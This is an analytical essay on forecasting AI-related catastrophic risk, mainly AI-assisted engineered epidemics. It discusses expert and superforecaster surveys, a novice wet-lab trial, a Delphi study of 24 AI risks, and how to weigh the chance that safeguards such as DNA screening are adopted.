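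The effect is hard to measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on markets where people bet on future events, discusses the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. A confident forecast could make the favourite's supporters complacent, encourage others to join them or alarm their opponents into voting. If a market gives one side an 85% chance and the other wins, the market may have been wrong, or its forecast may have helped cause the upset. Separating these explanations would require knowing how people would have voted without the forecast.

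Experts who fear complacency have a reason to leave the likely response to a hazard out of their public statements. The forecasting essay argues that climate scientists worry about this. If they predicted less warming because governments will probably cut emissions, governments might feel less pressure to cut them. The same could happen with AI if governments read that the technology would be safe because they would regulate it.

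Preparations, like forecasts, can cause complacency. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a US government report, warned that official help might encourage firms to neglect their own repairs. The government therefore insisted that each firm was responsible for its own systems. The report also found that public scrutiny had led firms to spend more on repairs, so they did respond to what people were saying about the danger.

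A reassuring forecast does no harm when the people responsible understand that it assumes they will do their work. The forecasting essay gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win. This is harder for one hospital among thousands, which may see a reassuring forecast and assume that the others will solve the problem.

A reassuring forecast is also safer once most of the work is done. In late 1999, after the final official assessment of repairs, President Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. Umpleby notes that the government had long said it wanted to prevent panic as well as repair equipment, so even then people couldn't tell whether officials were calm because the systems were ready or because they wanted the public to stay calm.

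## Forecasts with and without mitigation

A reassuring forecast is easier to judge alongside a forecast of what would happen without the expected safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives both forecasts for a widely feared use of AI, helping someone start an epidemic. The institute calls this 2025 study the largest yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

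### The risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

According to TIME, between December 2024 and February 2025 the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

Participants then estimated the risk again for each of 13 imagined achievements by language models, assuming that a test in early 2026 had demonstrated it. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam about failed experiments on which leading experts score about 22%. On that assumption, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5%.

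In a separate scenario, participants assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that developers had to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders.

| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk |
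|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because participants considered the safeguards only in the influenza scenario. TIME's article compared it with the 1.5% and didn't mention influenza, which makes the safeguards look slightly more effective than the experts judged them to be.

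In the influenza scenario, the experts expected safeguards to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. Since the epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, that reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. This is good support for the view that countervailing mechanisms could contain even a very dangerous capability. But the experts assumed that governments and companies had adopted the safeguards, so the 0.4% forecast doesn't account for the chance that they won't.

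### A benchmark that AI passed early

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already could. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

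TIME's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI had passed it. A participant who still stood by that answer and had learned nothing else important should have accepted the headline's conclusion.

But the early date probably explains part of the 1.5%. A participant's overall estimate should be an average of the risk if AI passes the test by early 2026 and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each is. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk after a pass is 1.5%, the chance of a pass can be at most 20%, because 20% × 1.5% already makes 0.3%. (Medians needn't follow this rule exactly, but a low chance of an early pass fits the late dates that participants gave.) To someone who expected a late pass, an early one would suggest that AI in general was advancing faster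 than they had thought. The 1.5% may therefore reflect fears about much more than AI's ability to answer virology questions.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a model called Beam, points out that the test is also only indirect evidence of danger. Experts who gave a high figure may have assumed that a model that scored well would also help greatly in the laboratory.

The forecast could depend heavily on that assumption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an expert thinks that a model that passes the test has an 80% chance of greatly helping novices, and that the yearly risk is 1.8% if it does and 0.3% if it doesn't. Her forecast after a pass is 80% × 1.8% + 20% × 0.3%, or 1.5%. If she then lowers the 80% to 20% because of a laboratory trial, her forecast falls to 0.6%, even though the test score hasn't changed.

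### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory began in June 2025, two months after o3's result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a second survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

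| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The median forecast for people with language models was about five times the actual result. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest away, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance.

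The forecasts look more accurate when judged by how much difference people expected AI to make. Virologists expected far too many novices to succeed, but their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.33. The Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted to the trial gives almost the same figure, 1.32, for completing the three core tasks. Its 95% credible interval, from 0.69 to 2.35, includes all three forecast ratios in the table. So although the trial clearly shows that forecasters overestimated how many people with AI would succeed, it is much weaker evidence that they overestimated uplift.

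Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test and overestimated how well people using AI would do in the laboratory. The forecasts came from different panels, so the same people may not have made both errors. Still, raising or lowering all expert forecasts would not correct both. A forecaster who had known in advance that o3 would pass the test might have overestimated the laboratory results even more.

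Three months after the first questionnaire, the institute told participants the trial's result and showed them one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

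A small reduction seems reasonable, since the trial did not rule out a substantial effect and anyone planning an attack in 2028 could use better models. The estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. Some of the convergence may be conformity, since participants had seen what the others thought.

This second survey also gives some evidence about how people reacted to o3's success. It began after August 2025, yet its first median forecast was 0.3%, the same as experts had given before AI passed the virology test and far below 1.5%. This was even though the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the new panel never thought the test so important, or hadn't heard the result. The institute planned to question the original participants again, which would be a fairer check on whether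 they changed their minds as they had said they would.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would conclude from a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of people with language models succeeded, against 5% of those without, the median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half the trial participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. Multiplying the success rate by ten multiplied the estimated risk by only about four. This makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several things that an attacker needs.

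The forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They may have overcorrected, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back. Repeating the trial once might not show whether they did, because in a group of 77, 7% is five or six people and 11% is eight or nine, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

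### The Delphi study

Both of those surveys concerned one kind of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts considered only risks in their own fields and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years.

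The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. Experts answered separately for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

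| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These are averages across the experts. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

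The figures are high partly because of how "catastrophic" is defined. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. If an expert added up losses over the whole period, a problem that cost slightly more than $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic after five years. Financial losses alone can meet the definition, so the 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. The figures for different risks also cannot be added together, because one event may belong to several categories. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count as both a dangerous capability and a use of weapons.

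### What the fall from 21.5% to 12% means

Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts which policies to assume, so the forecasts don't establish that sensible policies would cut the danger nearly in half. They kept the description short on purpose because they worried that a detail such as a percentage of national income would influence people without meaning much to them. They acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind. One may have imagined voluntary testing, for example, and another a licensing system with inspectors. The Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario is more useful for decisions because it specifies the safeguards.

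How much a risk fell is also hard to interpret. The risk from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, which might mean experts consider the race between developers easy to slow down. They may instead have thought mitigation was already under way, or the risk may have fallen further than others because it started high. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The way experts were selected probably raised the estimates as well. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than those who don't, and each expert answered questions about the subject they had chosen to study.

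Saeri and colleagues cite far lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. In one of those tournaments, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, so much of the difference may come from the definition. But different groups also disagree when they answer the same question. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which analyses an earlier tournament, reports median probabilities of 0.8% from superforecasters and 3% from biorisk experts for a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 0.01% and 1%.

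It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters have a good record, and they came closest on the Active Site trial. But that record covers events that happen often enough for forecasts to be checked, and the generalist forecasters in the institute's first study also expected AI's capabilities to arrive later than they did. The tournament figures are a good reason not to treat 21.5% as a measured frequency, but they don't show that the right number is below 1%.

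The experts agreed more about who would be hurt and who should act. On a five-point scale, they typically rated AI users and the public 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but rated the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They rated developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 or 5 for responsibility. They considered developers less vulnerable than the public, with lawsuits and reputational damage as the main risks.

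The same division exists in aviation, where passengers can die in a crash but aren't expected to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation connects those responsible for safety with those at risk through compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, which are weak or missing for AI. This matters for forecasting because the mitigation scenario assumes that developers and governments will make the effort even though much of the benefit would go to other people.

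### Naming the hazard and the safeguards

Turning such surveys into an all-things-considered forecast takes several more steps. The forecaster first describes the hazard precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had caused the harm. For example, "An epidemic that somebody causes with help from AI kills more than 100,000 people in 2028" is much better than "AI causes a biological disaster", which is too vague.

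In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) recommend even more detail. They quote a scenario that the US government gave to insurers, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers had to estimate their losses from it, although nothing like it had happened. They propose that one team write such scenarios for AI, including what might have prevented the harm, and that a separate team estimate the probabilities and losses. Separating the teams is sensible because people who have just written a convincing scenario may find it hard to call it unlikely.

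Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how to turn a precise description into a number. He considers only attacks in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, which excludes governments and anthrax. His model multiplies estimates of the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make the virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the share of attacks that would become epidemics. Multiplying the resulting probability by the estimated number of deaths gives the expected harm.

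Righetti then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan a workable attack. The number of people who could engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and his central estimate of the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk rises by a smaller factor partly because he thinks someone with a biology PhD is at least five times as likely to try as the less specialised people who make up most of the newcomers.

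These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the median estimate from a panel of 11 reviewers was 0.6%. His 1.0% is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.25% and 1.5%, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the institute helped him run his survey and he co-authored the Active Site trial.

The forecaster also has to list which safeguards the starting figure already includes. Righetti's 1.0% estimate assumes no new mitigation but allows for the chance that existing defences stop the attacker. Multiplying it by the chance that the police fail would therefore count the effect of policing twice.

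### Will anyone adopt the safeguards?

The Forecasting Research Institute's two figures for the influenza scenario can now serve as an example. Let *a* be the chance that all the safeguards are in place by the start of 2028:

*Yearly risk = a × 0.4% + (1 − a) × 1.25%*

With a 50% chance of adoption, this gives 0.2% + 0.625%, or about 0.83%.

| Chance of adoption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17% |
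| 50% | 0.83% |
| 90% | 0.49% |

The 50% figure is only illustrative, and it looks too high for the complete set of safeguards. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary and says that American rules on DNA screening don't cover the whole private market. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains that presidents Biden and Trump both issued orders that made federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen. Buyers without federal money can ignore that condition. Keeping the weights of leading models private would be even harder, since several companies now publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best closed ones.

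The relevant chance of adoption is the chance once AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Evidence of that would alarm governments far more than anything published so far, so their slow progress today may be a poor guide. Schubert calls the failure to account for such responses sleepwalk bias. A sceptic can answer that a model with this ability might already be on thousands of private computers by the time anyone had run the trial. This objection applies less to DNA screening, because a new law would cover every later order.

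The disagreement over adoption matters less than the disagreement over starting estimates. Moving from 10% to 90% cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.4, while the middle half of starting estimates in the institute's second survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Forecasters' differences over whether governments will respond may explain some of that range, but most of it probably comes from differences over how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

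The experts presumably allowed for some dangerous orders getting past a screening law when they chose 0.4%, so it would be wrong to reduce the safeguard's estimated benefit again for ordinary imperfections. A further reduction is right if the real safeguard is weaker than the one they imagined, for example because the law exempts small suppliers.

### Why the 0.83% is only an illustration

The calculation assumes that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, so a full forecast must also include the probability of that happening. If that probability were 40%, and the risk otherwise were 0.3%, the total risk would be 40% × 0.83% + 60% × 0.3%, or about 0.51%. This is a little too high, because the experts' 0.3% already included some chance that AI would become so capable.

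There is also a mathematical problem with using medians. The person with the middle answer to one question may be far from the middle on another. Suppose there are only three experts, and each thinks adoption has a 50% chance:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Second expert | 1.25% | 1.2% | 1.23% |
| Third expert | 5% | 0.4% | 2.70% |
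| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 1.23% |

Combining the median forecasts of 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them gives an overall risk of 0.83%, but the median of the experts' overall forecasts is 1.23%. None of the three experts believes that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. It would be better to ask each expert for the risk with safeguards, the risk without them and the chance that they are adopted, calculate that expert's overall forecast, and then take the median. Combining figures from different surveys adds further errors, because the panels, dates and definitions differ.

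### Dependence and timing

Governments and companies may adopt some safeguards and not others. Suppose that protection for models and DNA screening each have a 50% chance of adoption. If the two decisions are independent, there is a 25% chance of both, a 50% chance of only one and a 25% chance of neither. If a single political change would decide both, there is a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. How much this difference affects risk depends on how useful each safeguard is without the other.

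| | Independent decisions | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard alone cuts the risk to 0.5% | 0.66% | 0.83% |
| One safeguard alone cuts the risk only to 1.1% | 0.96% | 0.83% |

If either safeguard would be nearly enough by itself, it is dangerous for both to depend on the same decision. But if attackers can easily bypass one safeguard when the other is missing, having both or neither is safer on average than often having only one.

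In practice, company action and government action are likely to be correlated. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition both discourages precautions and tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, so it could cause both kinds of action to fail. A forecaster who gives each a separate probability should therefore ask how likely the government is to act if the companies haven't.

Timing can matter as much as adoption. Suppose the dangerous capability arrives at the start of one year and the safeguards take effect two years later. The risk is 1.25% in each of the first two years and 0.4% in each of the next three, or about 3.6% over five years. It would be about 2.0% with safeguards in place from the start and about 6.1% with none at all. The two-year delay loses roughly two-fifths of the safeguards' benefit, even though they work as intended. The true loss could be larger, because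 an attacker could buy DNA before the law took effect and use it afterwards.

### Updating the forecast

New evidence should change only the estimate it concerns. A trial in which many more novices succeeded would raise the chance that the capability exists, but wouldn't show that a screening law works less well. If a law failed to pass, the chance of adoption, *a*, would fall. If *a* fell from 50% to 20%, the risk in the influenza scenario would rise from 0.83% to 1.08%, even though the technology hadn't changed.

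It helps to decide beforehand how a result would change a forecast. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk under several possible outcomes of a future trial. If 25% of novices with AI succeed in that trial, anyone can check whether the forecasters move to about 0.7%, their estimate for that outcome, or find reasons not to. If publishing the forecast leads governments to adopt screening, the forecaster should change only the estimated chance of adoption.

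Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens teaches a forecaster very little. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1.25% or 0.4%. After ten years without an epidemic, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to about 48%. Forecasters will learn faster from events that happen more often, such as laboratory trials, attempts that the police stop, and test orders placed to see whether DNA suppliers refuse them.
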